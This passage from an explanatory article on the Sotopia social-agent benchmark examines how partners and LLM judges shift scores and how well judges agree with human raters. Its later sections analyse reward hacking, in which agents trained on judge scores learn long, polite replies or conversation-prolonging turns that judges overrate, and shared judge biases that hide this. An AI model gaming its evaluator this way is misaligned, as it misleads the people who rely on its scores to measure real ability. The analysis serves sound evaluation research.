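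| Agent tested | Partner: Qwen2.5-7B | Partner: Qwen3-8B | Partner: Qwen3.5-35B | Partner: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.49 | 8.77 | 7.75 | 6.95 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 7.29 | 6.46 | 6.43 | 6.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.51 | 6.12 | 6.52 | 6.58 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.14 | 5.51 | 5.57 | 7.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.38 | 4.03 | 4.58 | 4.18 |

The 2023 pattern has reversed for GPT-5.5, which did best with the two smallest partners and worst with a copy of itself. This is likely because the weak models of 2023 couldn't keep a conversation going, which ruined the episode for both sides, whereas a small model in 2026 can follow the conversation but is easier to persuade. Sotopia-hard also contains sharper conflicts than the full set, where GPT-5.5's scores varied much less, from 8.22 to 8.88.

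Two copies of GPT-5.5 may also be scoring close to the maximum that two agents can reach together. In a scenario like the antique chair, the buyer and the seller can't both score 10, so an average of 6.95 could reflect how much the goals conflict as well as how skilled the agents are.

The partner also affects how far ahead GPT-5.5 appears to be. With Qwen3-8B as the partner, GPT-5.5 leads the best of the small models by 2.31 points. With GPT-5.5 as the partner, the lead surprisingly disappears. Gemma-3-4B, a very small model from Google, scores 0.10 higher than GPT-5.5, a difference well within the variation between repeated runs.

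When Gemma was paired with GPT-5.5, Gemma averaged −0.12 for relationship and GPT-5.5 averaged 2.28. Gemma may therefore have got its way by being disagreeable with a partner that tends to give in. If so, a high goal score against an accommodating partner is partly a reward for pushiness, and is best read alongside the relationship score.

### Why the human scores of 2023 are no yardstick for GPT-5.5

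Models may have overtaken people, but comparing GPT-5.5's 7.99 with the 6.15 that people scored in 2023 can't establish it. Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-v4-flash as the judge instead of GPT-4, used a different set of tasks, and had GPT-5.5 play only against models. It is also unclear what scoring instructions they used, because the goal instructions in their paper allow only a 0 or a 1, but their Sotopia results are on a scale from 0 to 10.

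Such changes can shift scores by more than the gap between people and GPT-4. Both of these 2026 papers tested Qwen2.5-7B on Sotopia-hard before training it. The model scored 5.90 in one paper, which used GPT-4o as partner and judge. It averaged 4.55 in the other, by Wang and colleagues, where its best result with any partner was 5.38. This 1.35-point difference is larger than the 1.10 to 1.30 points by which people beat GPT-4 in 2023.

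Other papers use different judges. *One Model, All Roles* (2026), for instance, keeps the seven dimensions and their original ranges but uses GPT-5-Chat as the judge.

The 2026 experiments described here had no human players, so the human baseline for Sotopia-hard is still the 60 episodes from 2023, which were scored by a judge that researchers have since replaced. A fair comparison would have people and current models play the same tasks against the same partners, with the same judge scoring everyone. Rescoring the 60 human episodes with a current judge would be an easier first step.

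### Newer models and a crowded top

Scores for newer models also depend on how researchers run the models. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-Flash, in ordinary conversation, scored 7.92 on goal when it replied without reasoning first and 8.19 when it reasoned. It scored 8.66 when it made its moves as tool calls. Its overall score rose from 3.52 in conversation without reasoning to 3.91 with tool calls. Goal accounts for about 27% of that rise, less than relationship, which went from 1.85 to 2.71.

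With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, reasoning before each reply raised the goal score slightly, from 8.02 to 8.09, but lowered the overall score from 3.73 to 3.67, because the model did worse on relationship and financial benefit. The differences are small, but whether reasoning appears to help depends on which score is reported.

As models improve, the goal score may stop distinguishing between them, as believability did in 2023. In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models on everyday coordination problems adapted from Sotopia, such as splitting a repair bill or finding a time to meet. Every model played against Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3.8-Max scored the episodes. Twelve of the thirteen had goal scores between 9.12 and 9.75. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored only 0.63 points below GPT-6 Astra, the highest scorer.

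Kang and colleagues could also check the outcomes. After each conversation, both agents wrote down the plan they thought they had agreed on. A program then tested whether the two records matched and met both sides' private conditions, and a judge checked that the conversation supported the plan. By this standard, GPT-4o succeeded in 51% of tasks and GPT-6 Astra in 81%, although their goal scores differed only slightly.

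The ranking of the models also changed. GPT-5.6 Luna had a higher goal score than Gemini 3.7 Flash (9.61 against 9.54) but succeeded in 52% of tasks, compared with 82.5% for Gemini. Across all thirteen models, 36% of the conversations with a goal score of 8 or more failed the check. That share may differ for Sotopia's own tasks, because these problems are easier to verify than a dispute over a blanket and usually have a plan that suits both sides.

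## How far the automatic judge agrees with people

A Sotopia score is a language model's rating of a conversation, and it can be wrong. Kang and colleagues found failed plans in many conversations with high goal scores. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with human ratings in 2023, and later studies often cite that comparison to justify using a model as the judge. The comparison supports the goal score fairly well, but it gives much weaker support for several of the other dimensions.

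### The human ratings

Zhou and colleagues collected human ratings for 222 episodes, 180 between two models and 42 with at least one human player. Two workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, rated each episode without knowing whether a person or a model had played each character.

Zhou and colleagues accepted 43 of 235 candidate raters. Each candidate rated a sample episode, and the team rejected those whose ratings correlated poorly with the researchers' own. The team also read the candidates' written reasons. Later, they reviewed the work of the quarter of raters who agreed least with the others, and had episodes rated again if the written reasons didn't follow the guidelines.

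This screening probably made the ratings more careful, but it also selected people who read the scale as the researchers do. GPT-4 received instructions from the same researchers, so people who had never seen the guidelines might agree less with both the raters and GPT-4.

A rater gave 14 scores per episode, seven for each character, and wrote a reason for each score. This took 10 to 15 minutes, including reading the conversation, or about a minute per score.

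Like the judge, the raters saw both characters' goals. They could therefore check whether the buyer of the antique chair paid $80, but they also knew the seller's target, which the buyer didn't know. A sensible offer can look too high to someone who knows that the seller would have accepted less. If the judge and the raters both make this mistake, comparing their scores won't reveal it.

### How far the raters agreed with each other

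If two careful people can't agree on a score, no judge can agree with both of them. To measure agreement between raters, Zhou and colleagues merged the 11 points of each scale into five bins of equal width and calculated a free-marginal kappa. This statistic corrects for the agreement that guessing would produce:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here P is the share of rating pairs that fall in the same bin, and k is the number of bins. Two raters who pick bins at random agree 1/k of the time, which is 0.2 for five bins. Kappa is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as random guessers.

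Zhou and colleagues call the reported kappa of 0.503 moderate. Assuming chance agreement of 0.2, it means that two raters put the same character in the same bin about 60% of the time (0.503 × 0.8 + 0.2 ≈ 0.60).

The paper's appendix also gives a "pairwise agreement" of about 85%, without a definition, which makes it harder to interpret than the 60%. It can't be the P in the formula. For relationship, for example, the pairwise figure is 95%, while the kappa implies that raters chose the same bin only 33% of the time.

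Even the 60% figure makes agreement look better than it is, because it comes from a kappa of 0.503, which is a plain average of seven very different kappas. Three dimensions (secret, social rules and financial benefit) have kappas above 0.7. The other four average only 0.28, which corresponds to 42% agreement.

### How far GPT-4 agreed with the raters

Zhou and colleagues averaged the human ratings of each character and calculated the Pearson correlation between these averages and GPT-4's scores. If x is the human score, y is GPT-4's score, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages over all characters, the correlation is

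r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The correlation is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall together in a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises. It ignores whether one set is higher overall than the other. If the raters give four characters 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the judge gives them 5, 6, 7 and 8, the correlation is 1, although the judge's first score is three points higher than the raters'.

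The table shows the agreement between raters, with the percentages worked out from the five-bin kappas, and then the judge's correlation with the raters.

| Dimension | Kappa between raters | Implied agreement between raters | Judge's correlation, model players | Judge's correlation, human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.38 | 51% | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial benefit | 0.71 | 77% | 0.62 | 0.34 |
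| Relationship | 0.16 | 33% | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.20 | 36% | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge | 0.37 | 49% | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Social rules | 0.75 | 80% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Secret | 0.95 | 96% | 0.22 | none given |

GPT-4's scores match human scores most closely on the goal dimension, which is also the one later work relies on most. The correlation there is 0.71, so the human scores account for about half of the variation in GPT-4's scores (0.71² ≈ 0.50). They account for about a fifth of the variation for believability and about a twentieth for secret.

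Some of the disagreement comes from the human ratings, because an average of two ratings is a noisy estimate of what a large panel of people would say. This noise lowers the correlation even for an excellent judge, so GPT-4's scores might correlate with a large panel's average at more than 0.71.

Relationship has the lowest kappa but a respectable correlation. This is possible because kappa counts every disagreement equally. If a bin boundary falls between 1 and 2, two raters who give those scores count as disagreeing just as much as two who give −5 and 5. Near misses lower a correlation much less than large disagreements do.

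Zhou and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is better at scoring models than at scoring people, because the correlations are lower for human players on every dimension except goal. But the correlation for social rules is also higher for human players. The human sample is also small, with at most 84 human-played characters in the 42 episodes. If there were 60, a measured correlation of 0.27 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.02 to 0.49. By the same rough calculation, only the fall for financial benefit is clearly larger than chance would produce. The results therefore give good reason to trust the goal score for human players, but leave the other dimensions uncertain.

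Zhou and colleagues also tried to improve the judge by describing each part of the scale in more detail. They told it, for example, that a relationship score from −5 to −3 means a significant decline with growing conflict. The correlation stayed at 0.71 for goal but fell from 0.45 to 0.35 for believability and from 0.22 to 0.03 for secret. With Llama-2 as the judge, the correlation for goal was only 0.24.

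### High agreement about secrets, low correlation

The secret dimension has the highest agreement between raters but the lowest correlation with the judge. This can happen because almost nobody leaks a secret, so nearly every rating is at or near zero.

The reported kappa of 0.95 for secret ratings doesn't establish that people can recognise a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that 98% of these ratings fall in the top bin. Two raters who chose the top bin at that rate without reading the conversation would both choose it 0.98 × 0.98, or 96%, of the time, which is as much agreement as a kappa of 0.95 implies. The free-marginal formula treats this agreement as far above chance because it assumes that random raters would use all five bins equally.

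Other versions of kappa estimate chance agreement from how often the raters use each category. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), a paper on an unrelated subject, contains an example of the difference this makes. GPT-5 and human annotators gave the same verdict, yes or not-yes, on 122 of 130 items, or 93.8%. But the humans had said yes to 122 of the items, and GPT-5 agreed with them on only one of the other eight. Cohen's kappa, which accounts for this imbalance, is 0.18, while the free-marginal formula would give 0.88.

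The correlation of 0.22 is more informative about secrets because it depends on whether GPT-4 and the raters gave low scores to the same characters. But with so few leaks, it may reflect a handful of episodes.

The experiment with human players on the 20 hard tasks suggests that GPT-4 misses some leaks. GPT-4 gave every group of players an average secret score of exactly 0, the maximum, so it can't have found any leaks. The human raters gave an average of −0.50 to people playing each other, so they must have found at least one. GPT-4's identical scores may also explain the missing correlation in the table, since a correlation can't be calculated when one set of scores never varies.

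Later studies report both problems. *Sentipolis* (2026), which simulates characters with changing emotions, also scores social rules, but calls the agreement figures for that dimension uninformative because violations were so rare. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 recorded far fewer safety problems than human raters, even on measures that the humans scored consistently. A secret or social rules score close to zero is therefore weak evidence that an agent behaved well, and anyone concerned about leaks should have people read the transcripts.

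### The judge's generosity

More than 74% of GPT-4's scores fell within one standard deviation of the human scores. When GPT-4 disagreed with the raters, it was more likely to score higher than lower. Its average scores were within or close to the range of human ratings on most dimensions, but often well above it on secret and social rules.

How generous GPT-4 was depended on which model it was scoring:

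| Player | Goal: judge | Goal: raters | Believability: judge | Believability: raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7.62 | 7.30 | 9.28 | 7.63 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.45 | 5.19 | 9.15 | 6.80 |
| Llama-2 | 5.38 | 4.27 | 8.10 | 4.28 |

The scores show no sign that GPT-4 favoured its own play when judging. On the goal dimension, its scores were higher than the human raters' by 0.32 points for its own play and by over a point for each of the other two models. On believability, they were higher by 1.65 points for its own play and by 3.82 for Llama-2. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 scored all the episodes and the raters scored only a sample.

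If the pattern is real, the scores GPT-4 gives as a judge understate the differences between models. On the goal dimension, GPT-4 led Llama-2 by 2.24 points in the judge's scores and by 3.03 points in the human raters' scores.

The judge doesn't always score agents higher than people do. On the hard tasks with human players, it gave GPT-4 a goal score of 4.85, below the raters' 5.25. Subtracting a fixed amount from every goal score would therefore not correct the judge's errors.

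### What averaging can repair

Researchers rarely care about the score of a single episode. They average over many, which removes some of the judge's errors but not others. It helps to think of each score as

judge's score = human score + bias + random error

Random errors tend to cancel out in an average because they are as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the error in an average over n episodes has a standard deviation of 2/√n, which is about 0.24 points for the 70 tasks of the larger Sotopia-hard set and about 0.09 for the full 450. A judge that is often wrong about individual conversations can therefore still give a useful average. When two models are compared on the 70 tasks, the error in the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of about 0.34 points, so random judge error could easily produce a lead of 0.1.

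Adding more episodes doesn't reduce the judge's bias. If the bias is equal for both models, it cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other. But if the judge overrates one model by 0.3 points and the other by 1.2, the measured difference between them is off by 0.9 points. A judge that overrates long, polite replies would have this kind of unequal bias. So would a judge whose weaknesses an agent has learned to exploit during training, and that risk is greatest when the same judge provides the training signal.

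*Beyond One Path* (2026), a benchmark of how creatively agents solve problems, uses its judge's scores mainly to compare averages. On individual records, those scores correlated with human scores at 0.56. *SOTOPIA-S4* (2025), which presents software for running Sotopia-style simulations, describes its automatic scores as a quick tool for preliminary analysis and does not present them as better than human evaluation.

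Averages are less suitable for choosing which episodes to train on, or for telling a user that a particular conversation went well. These uses depend on scores for individual episodes, where errors don't average out.

### A checklist for believability

The 222 episodes in the 2023 study were short and independent. Goel and Zhu (2025), in *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA*, had the same two characters meet in about 40 episodes in a row, with a memory of their earlier meetings. GPT-4 was again the judge. When Goel and Zhu read the episodes, they found that GPT-4 overrated believability, mostly late in the chain, when its input had become very long. It missed cases where characters repeated themselves or brought up a previous situation as if it were the current one.

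They gave GPT-4 a checklist of eight requirements. A character should:

- not keep repeating the same sentence or sentiment;
- stay true to its own traits;
- speak in line with its own goals;
- leave promptly once it has achieved its goal;
- not recite its private goal word for word;
- not stall;
- respond to what the other character says;
- begin in a way that fits the current scenario.

GPT-4 marks each item as passed or failed, and every failure takes 5 points off the believability score:

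believability = max(initial score − 5 × failed items, 0)

The penalty is severe, since a character that starts with a 9 drops to 4 after failing one item and to 0 after failing two. Some of the requirements are also debatable signs of realism. People often go on chatting after they have agreed on something, but a character that does so loses five points.

To check GPT-4's marking on the checklist, Goel and Zhu took 50 episodes that GPT-4 had passed and 50 it had failed for each item, shuffled them, and had a person mark them again. Across the eight items, the person agreed with GPT-4 in 671 of 800 cases, or 84%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 was weakest at detecting characters who recite their private goals, where the person disagreed with 17 of the 50 passes. It was too strict about the opening of the conversation, and the person disagreed with 17 of the 50 episodes it had failed.

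Narrow yes-or-no questions seem to make the judge more dependable than a general request to rate how natural someone is. But only one person checked the judge's answers, so there is no measure of how closely two people would have agreed. That person also checked only the individual items, not the final score. They considered 18% of the judge's failure verdicts mistaken, and each of those would have lowered a character's score by up to 5 points.

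People can agree about believability when they have suitable training and instructions. In *Sentipolis*, linguists from three institutions agreed with one another at 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, and the judge's agreement with them was 0.73. Sotopia's low figures for believability may therefore be partly due to its broad instructions and its raters, as well as to the difficulty of judging believability.

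### Newer judges on single replies

Automatic judges have improved since GPT-4, but one 2026 test gave discouraging results. In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show annotators a situation and two possible replies, and ask whether the first is better, the second is better, both are good or both are poor. In one situation, two former colleagues meet at a café. Alex has founded a company that has just raised money, while Jamie has worked three weekends in a row and is facing a reorganisation. Two models each write what Alex thinks and says next, and the annotator compares the results.

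For a test set called SocialArena-RewardBench, three experts settled the answers to 152 such comparisons. Other human annotators then gave the experts' answer 84% of the time. Four language models did far worse:

| Evaluator | Same answer as the experts | Similar reasons to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 84% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 16% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 45% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44% | 20% |
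| Qwen3-Max | 43% | 25% |

Random guessing among four answers would give 25%. With 152 comparisons, chance could move each result by about eight points in either direction. That could explain the differences between the models, but not the gap between models and people. The judges' written reasons matched the experts' even less often than their answers did.

Social Arena's judge does a quite different task from Sotopia's, so these figures don't mean that Sotopia's goal scores are wrong more than half the time. Sotopia's judge reads a whole conversation and checks it against a stated goal, such as a price. Social Arena's judge sees one further turn, with no private goal to check, and chooses between two replies that may both be reasonable. Correlation is also a less strict measure than an exact match. Under exact matching, if the experts consider both replies good and the judge slightly prefers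 one, it gets no credit, the same as if it had chosen a much worse reply.

The annotators also followed special rules. A reply loses, whatever its other merits, if the character's written thoughts clearly mistake what someone feels or believes. A compromise counts against a character if it solves the immediate problem but makes the character look weak in the long run. A judge with a different but defensible idea of tact could lose many points under these rules, which trained annotators would know to apply. Part of the 84% therefore reflects shared training, as with Sotopia's screened raters.

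The results are more relevant to Sotopia's relationship and believability scores, which depend on similar judgments of tact and character. On those dimensions, a newer model may disagree with people even if it is more capable than GPT-4, so its scores would need their own comparison with human ratings.

### Changing the judge

Many later papers have replaced GPT-4 with another model and still cite the 2023 comparison as support. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* is one of them, with GPT-4o as its main judge, but it also includes a test of what happens when the judge changes. The researchers trained a small Qwen model in two ways, with a standard reinforcement-learning method called GRPO and with their own variant, AMPO, which teaches the model to choose how much to reason before each reply. Three judges then scored the goal dimension:

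| Judge | GRPO, full set | AMPO, full set | GRPO, Sotopia-hard | AMPO, Sotopia-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.87 | 8.95 | 7.44 | 7.85 |
| Claude-4.0-Sonnet | 8.55 | 8.64 | 7.00 | 7.31 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.97 | 9.08 | 8.44 | 8.58 |

AMPO scored higher than GRPO with every judge, on both sets of tasks. But scores varied much more between judges than between methods. On Sotopia-hard, GRPO scored 7.00 with Claude and 8.44 with Llama, a gap of 1.44 points, while AMPO's lead was never more than 0.41. A paper that used Llama as its judge could therefore report a higher score for GRPO than a paper that used GPT-4o would report for AMPO.

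The size of the lead also depended on the judge, falling from 0.41 with GPT-4o to 0.14 with Llama on the hard tasks. The researchers describe Llama as less able to tell good play from bad and more inclined to give high scores. Goel and Zhu similarly found that Llama-3.1 couldn't properly separate successful conversations from unsuccessful ones, so they rejected it as a judge.

The unchanged order is reassuring, but the test compared two closely related methods, and three judges can share a bias. If all three give high scores to the same style of reply, they will agree with each other whether or not people agree with them. The researchers acknowledge that nobody had validated Claude or Llama against human ratings in Sotopia. Games with fixed rules allow a more independent check, and *SocialGym* (2026) compares judge scores with the results of such games.

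AMPO's developers also asked three people to compare its episodes directly with those of GRPO and two other methods, and they preferred AMPO on goal, relationship and financial benefit. These preferences are better evidence for the methods' ranking than agreement among judges, but they don't measure the size of the improvement in points.

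## What happens when agents are trained on the score

Errors in Sotopia's scores matter much more when agents are trained on them, as researchers have done since 2024, than when agents are only tested. If a judge overrates long, polite replies, test results will contain some error, but an agent trained on those scores will learn to write longer, more polite replies because each overrated reply becomes an example to copy. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises its score this way without getting better at what the score is meant to measure.

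Selecting the best-rated conversations is enough to cause the problem. Suppose conversations vary in true quality with a standard deviation of 1 point, the judge's errors also have a standard deviation of 1 point, and both follow a bell curve. The best-rated of ten conversations will be rated about 2.2 points above average, but its true quality will be only 1.1 points above average. Purely random errors do limited harm because they give the agent nothing to learn. Errors do more harm when they are tied to something in the text that an agent can learn to produce, such as length or a tidy statement of agreement.

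### Imitating GPT-4, then itself

*SOTOPIA-π* describes the training of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in five steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 100 new tasks, which don't overlap with the test tasks.
2. Two GPT-4 agents play each task ten times, with a different pair of characters each time, and GPT-4 gives both agents a goal score.
3. A filter keeps the two best-rated conversations for each side of each task, along with others in which both agents scored reasonably well.
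4. Mistral learns to produce the same action as GPT-4 at each turn, given what the agent could see at that point. This is called behaviour cloning.
5. The cloned model plays both sides itself, GPT-4 rates the results, and the model trains on the top 20% for each task. This is called self-reinforcement.

With GPT-3.5 as the partner and GPT-4 as the judge, Mistral's goal score on the full set rose from 5.07 to 7.27 after cloning and to 7.62 after both stages. GPT-4 also scored 7.62, but its scores on all seven dimensions match those in the original 2023 paper, so they were probably copied from it. That paper averaged GPT-4's score over four partners, two of them weaker than GPT-3.5, so the comparison may favor Mistral. On 140 episodes of the hard tasks, GPT-4 still scored higher, with 5.92 to Mistral's 5.34.

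Human raters then scored 28 of the hard episodes for each model, without knowing which character the tested model had played. These are the goal scores for those episodes:

| Agent | Judge | Human raters | Difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
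| Behaviour cloning only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| Both stages | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 | 0.58 |

Training raised Mistral's goal score by 2.46 points in the judge's ratings, but by only 1.40 in human ratings. The final agent scored 0.18 points below GPT-4 in the judge's ratings and 0.96 below it in human ratings. With so few episodes, neither the gain nor the gap with GPT-4 in human ratings is statistically significant at the 5% level. The human ratings do show significant improvements in believability, relationship and social rules.

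Most of the overrating appeared after Mistral learned to imitate GPT-4. The judge overrated untrained Mistral, the weakest model, by only 0.36 points, so a tendency to overrate weak models can't easily explain this pattern. Perhaps the small model copied GPT-4's manner better than the quality of its decisions, and the judge scored it higher for the manner. The correlation between the judge's ratings and human ratings also fell to 0.58 for the final agent, so another round of self-reinforcement would select episodes using less reliable ratings.

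The partner's scores also rose. According to the human raters, GPT-3.5 averaged 2.98 when it played untrained Mistral and 5.55 when it played the final agent, which scored only 4.29. When GPT-3.5 played GPT-4, it scored 3.64 and GPT-4 scored 5.25. The researchers conclude that training made mutually satisfying agreements more likely. Another possible explanation is that the trained agent conceded more than GPT-4 did.

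Training did little damage to Mistral's general knowledge. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 49.2% to 48.6%. In a scenario where a character wants to injure someone, untrained Mistral went ahead with the plan in all nine runs, while the final agent and GPT-4 each did so 44% of the time. But this is only one scenario, and the rate stayed at 100% after cloning alone or self-reinforcement alone.

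### Giving credit to single utterances

A goal score arrives only at the end of an episode, so it doesn't show which utterances helped. In a failed negotiation, a good question would get the same low mark as the blunder that lost the deal. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, therefore had GPT-4o read each finished episode and decide how much credit every utterance deserved. An utterance's reward is

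r = G × A

where G is the episode's score and A is the utterance's credit, from 0 to 1. With a credit of 2/3, an utterance earns 6 points in an episode that scored 9, but only 2 in an episode that scored 3.

Yu and colleagues calculated such rewards for the goal, relationship and knowledge dimensions, rescaled each to between 0 and 1, and took the unweighted average. They included relationship and knowledge because an utterance that builds rapport or draws out information may help the agent achieve its goal later.

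GPT-4o assigns credit after a conversation ends, but during training an agent needs a reward for a reply it has just written. Yu and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict the reward from the conversation so far. The agent was a Qwen2.5-7B model that had first been trained to imitate GPT-4o. At a given point in a conversation, it wrote 16 candidate replies. The reward model scored them, and GRPO made the replies that scored above the group's average more likely. The agent doesn't play out the rest of the conversation at this stage, so only the reward model can account for a reply's later effects.

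With GPT-4o as the judge and the cloned model as the partner, training with different rewards gave these goal scores on Sotopia-hard:

| Training | Goal score |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning only | 6.76 |
| Same score for every utterance, goal only | 5.61 |
| Credit for each utterance, goal only | 7.21 |
| Credit for each utterance, relationship only | 7.24 |
| Credit for each utterance, all three dimensions | 7.81 |

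Giving every utterance the episode's score produced a worse agent than using no reinforcement learning. Hindsight also helped, since the final agent scored only 6.69 when GPT-4o assigned credit without seeing the rest of the conversation. With GPT-4o as the partner, the agent trained with the full method scored 7.17, slightly above the 6.97 that GPT-4o scored in its place.

Training also made the agents worse at keeping secrets. On the full set of tasks, the average secret score fell from −0.09 after cloning to −0.61 after training on the three rewards combined, which is equivalent to completely leaking a critical secret in about one episode out of 16. None of the rewards had this effect alone, so the cause isn't obvious. The combined reward didn't include secret-keeping, and the overall score still rose from 3.55 to 3.94.

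The trained agent also wrote 77 words per utterance, compared with 37 after cloning, and its conversations averaged 19.6 turns, close to the limit of 20. Yu and colleagues present this as evidence that the agent hadn't collapsed into short, repetitive replies. It could also be a sign that the judge gives long answers higher scores and the agent learned to write them.

Researchers are still looking for better ways to divide credit among utterances. *SAVOIR* (2026) uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a result among the players who produced it. A player's Shapley value is the average amount that player adds to the result by joining the others, taken over every order in which the players could join. *SAVOIR* treats each utterance as a player.

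### Training over whole conversations

In SocialRL, published in September 2026, Wang and colleagues criticise single-reply training as short-sighted. Their agent plays complete conversations and receives a reward after each of its turns:

- before the last turn, reward = 0.3 × process score;
- at the last turn, reward = 0.3 × process score + outcome score.

The outcome score measures success at the end. The process score is a weighted average of six criteria:

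process score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆

The criteria are progress toward the goal, choice of tactics, handling of the other person's feelings, consistency with the character, fit with the conversation, and the quality of the reply as a single turn. For each criterion, a Qwen model writes two to four yes-or-no tests suited to that moment, and r is the share of those tests that the reply passes. The weights w sum to 1. They favour rapport and coherence early in the conversation, the goal in the middle, and finally a good ending that preserves the relationship.

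The agent learns through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. A second network, the value network, predicts how much reward is still to come. After each turn, the method calculates how much better or worse things went than predicted:

surprise = reward + 0.95 × new prediction − old prediction

Suppose the old prediction was 1.5, the agent earns 0.2, and the new prediction is 1.6, which becomes 1.52 after multiplying by a discount of 0.95. The surprise is 0.2 + 1.52 − 1.5 = 0.22. PPO adds this to the surprises from later turns, giving distant ones less weight, and makes the utterance more likely if the total is positive. A friendly opening that achieves nothing immediately can therefore still get credit if it leads to better results later.

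Both PPO and the process scores seem to matter. Wang and colleagues tested a trained Qwen2.5-7B against GPT-5.5 on held-out tasks from the *SOTOPIA-π* data, and it succeeded in 63.3% of conversations. The success rate was 53.4% with the same rewards but GRPO instead of PPO, and 53.2% without the process scores, barely above the untrained model's 52.5%.

But as written, the formula also rewards long conversations. Suppose every turn has a process score of 0.7, which earns 0.21 points. An agent that succeeds in four turns earns 0.84 + 1 = 1.84, while one that talks for ten turns and fails earns 2.10. Discounting later rewards by 5% per turn narrows this gap but doesn't reverse it. The criterion for turn quality is supposed to penalise stalling, so avoiding this problem depends on stalling turns getting low process scores.

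### The average gain of 9.2 points

Wang and colleagues trained four small models and report that goal achievement rose by an average of 9.2 percentage points across four benchmarks, compared with the untrained versions. The success rate rose by 10.7 points on the held-out tasks and by 9.6 on AgentSense, a benchmark built from film and television scripts. The goal score rose by 0.93 on the full Sotopia set and by 0.71 on Sotopia-hard, and the researchers multiplied these gains by ten to put all four on one scale. This scaling makes a tenth of a point on the goal score equal to one more success per hundred conversations in the average, though the two aren't equivalent.

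The average also hides large differences between partners. These are the gains for each partner, averaged over the four trained models:

| Partner | Held-out tasks, success rate | Full Sotopia, goal score | Sotopia-hard, goal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +10.2 points | +1.16 | +0.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | +9.1 points | +1.10 | +1.15 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +13.3 points | +1.10 | +0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | +10.5 points | +0.35 | −0.01 |

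On Sotopia-hard, training brought no average gain against GPT-5.5, the strongest partner. Two of the models scored lower after training, with Qwen3-8B falling from 6.58 to 5.94 and Gemma-3-4B from 7.05 to 6.22. Their relationship scores rose, so they may have become less insistent. The same trained models did much better with weaker partners, so an average over partners is a poor predictor of how they would do with a new partner.

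### Would several judges catch reward hacking?

Yu and colleagues argue that their agent's gains aren't due to reward hacking, because the gains persist when the judge or the partner changes. If the agent had only learned to exploit a quirk of GPT-4o, a judge without that quirk shouldn't give it a higher score. The table shows how many goal points the agent gained over the cloned model on Sotopia-hard. When they changed the judge, they kept the cloned model as the partner, and when they changed the partner, they kept GPT-4o as the judge.

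| Model | Gain with this judge | Gain with this partner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.48 |
| GPT-4 | 1.49 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.29 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| The cloned model | not tested | 0.99 |

Every gain is positive, which is good evidence that the agent didn't rely on a weakness found only in GPT-4o. The evidence from changing partners is weaker, because with Claude as the partner the goal score barely rose and the overall score fell from 3.35 to 3.24.

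Like AMPO's test with three judges, the argument is weak if the judges share a bias. Suppose all five give an extra half point to replies of more than 60 words. An agent that learns to write 77-word replies will gain half a point from every judge, and adding a sixth judge with the same preference won't reveal the bias. Shared biases are plausible because language models learn from much of the same text, and here they also follow the same scoring instructions. Yu and colleagues found that different models assigned similar credit to utterances, with correlations above 0.7. They take this as a sign of reliability, but it could also reflect shared mistakes.

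Human ratings are a better check, and they suggest a smaller improvement. Yu and colleagues had two people rate each of 28 conversations per method:

| Training method | GPT-4o's goal score | Human goal score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The *SOTOPIA-π* method | 6.84 | 5.41 | 0.67 |
| Credit for each utterance, goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 0.75 |
| Credit for each utterance, all three dimensions | 7.81 | 5.89 | 0.87 |

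GPT-4o scored the full method 0.97 points above the *SOTOPIA-π* method and 0.60 above the goal-only version. Human raters scored it 0.48 and 0.09 points above them. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o's scores are identical to those for the larger set of 140 hard episodes, so GPT-4o and the human raters may not have rated the same sample.

The correlation was highest for the full method, so GPT-4o's scores still separated that method's better conversations from its worse ones, which is reassuring after the drop to 0.58 in *SOTOPIA-π*. But the gap between GPT-4o's average and the human average was also largest for the full method, at 1.92 points. Most likely, training brought some real improvement and GPT-4o's scores overstated it.

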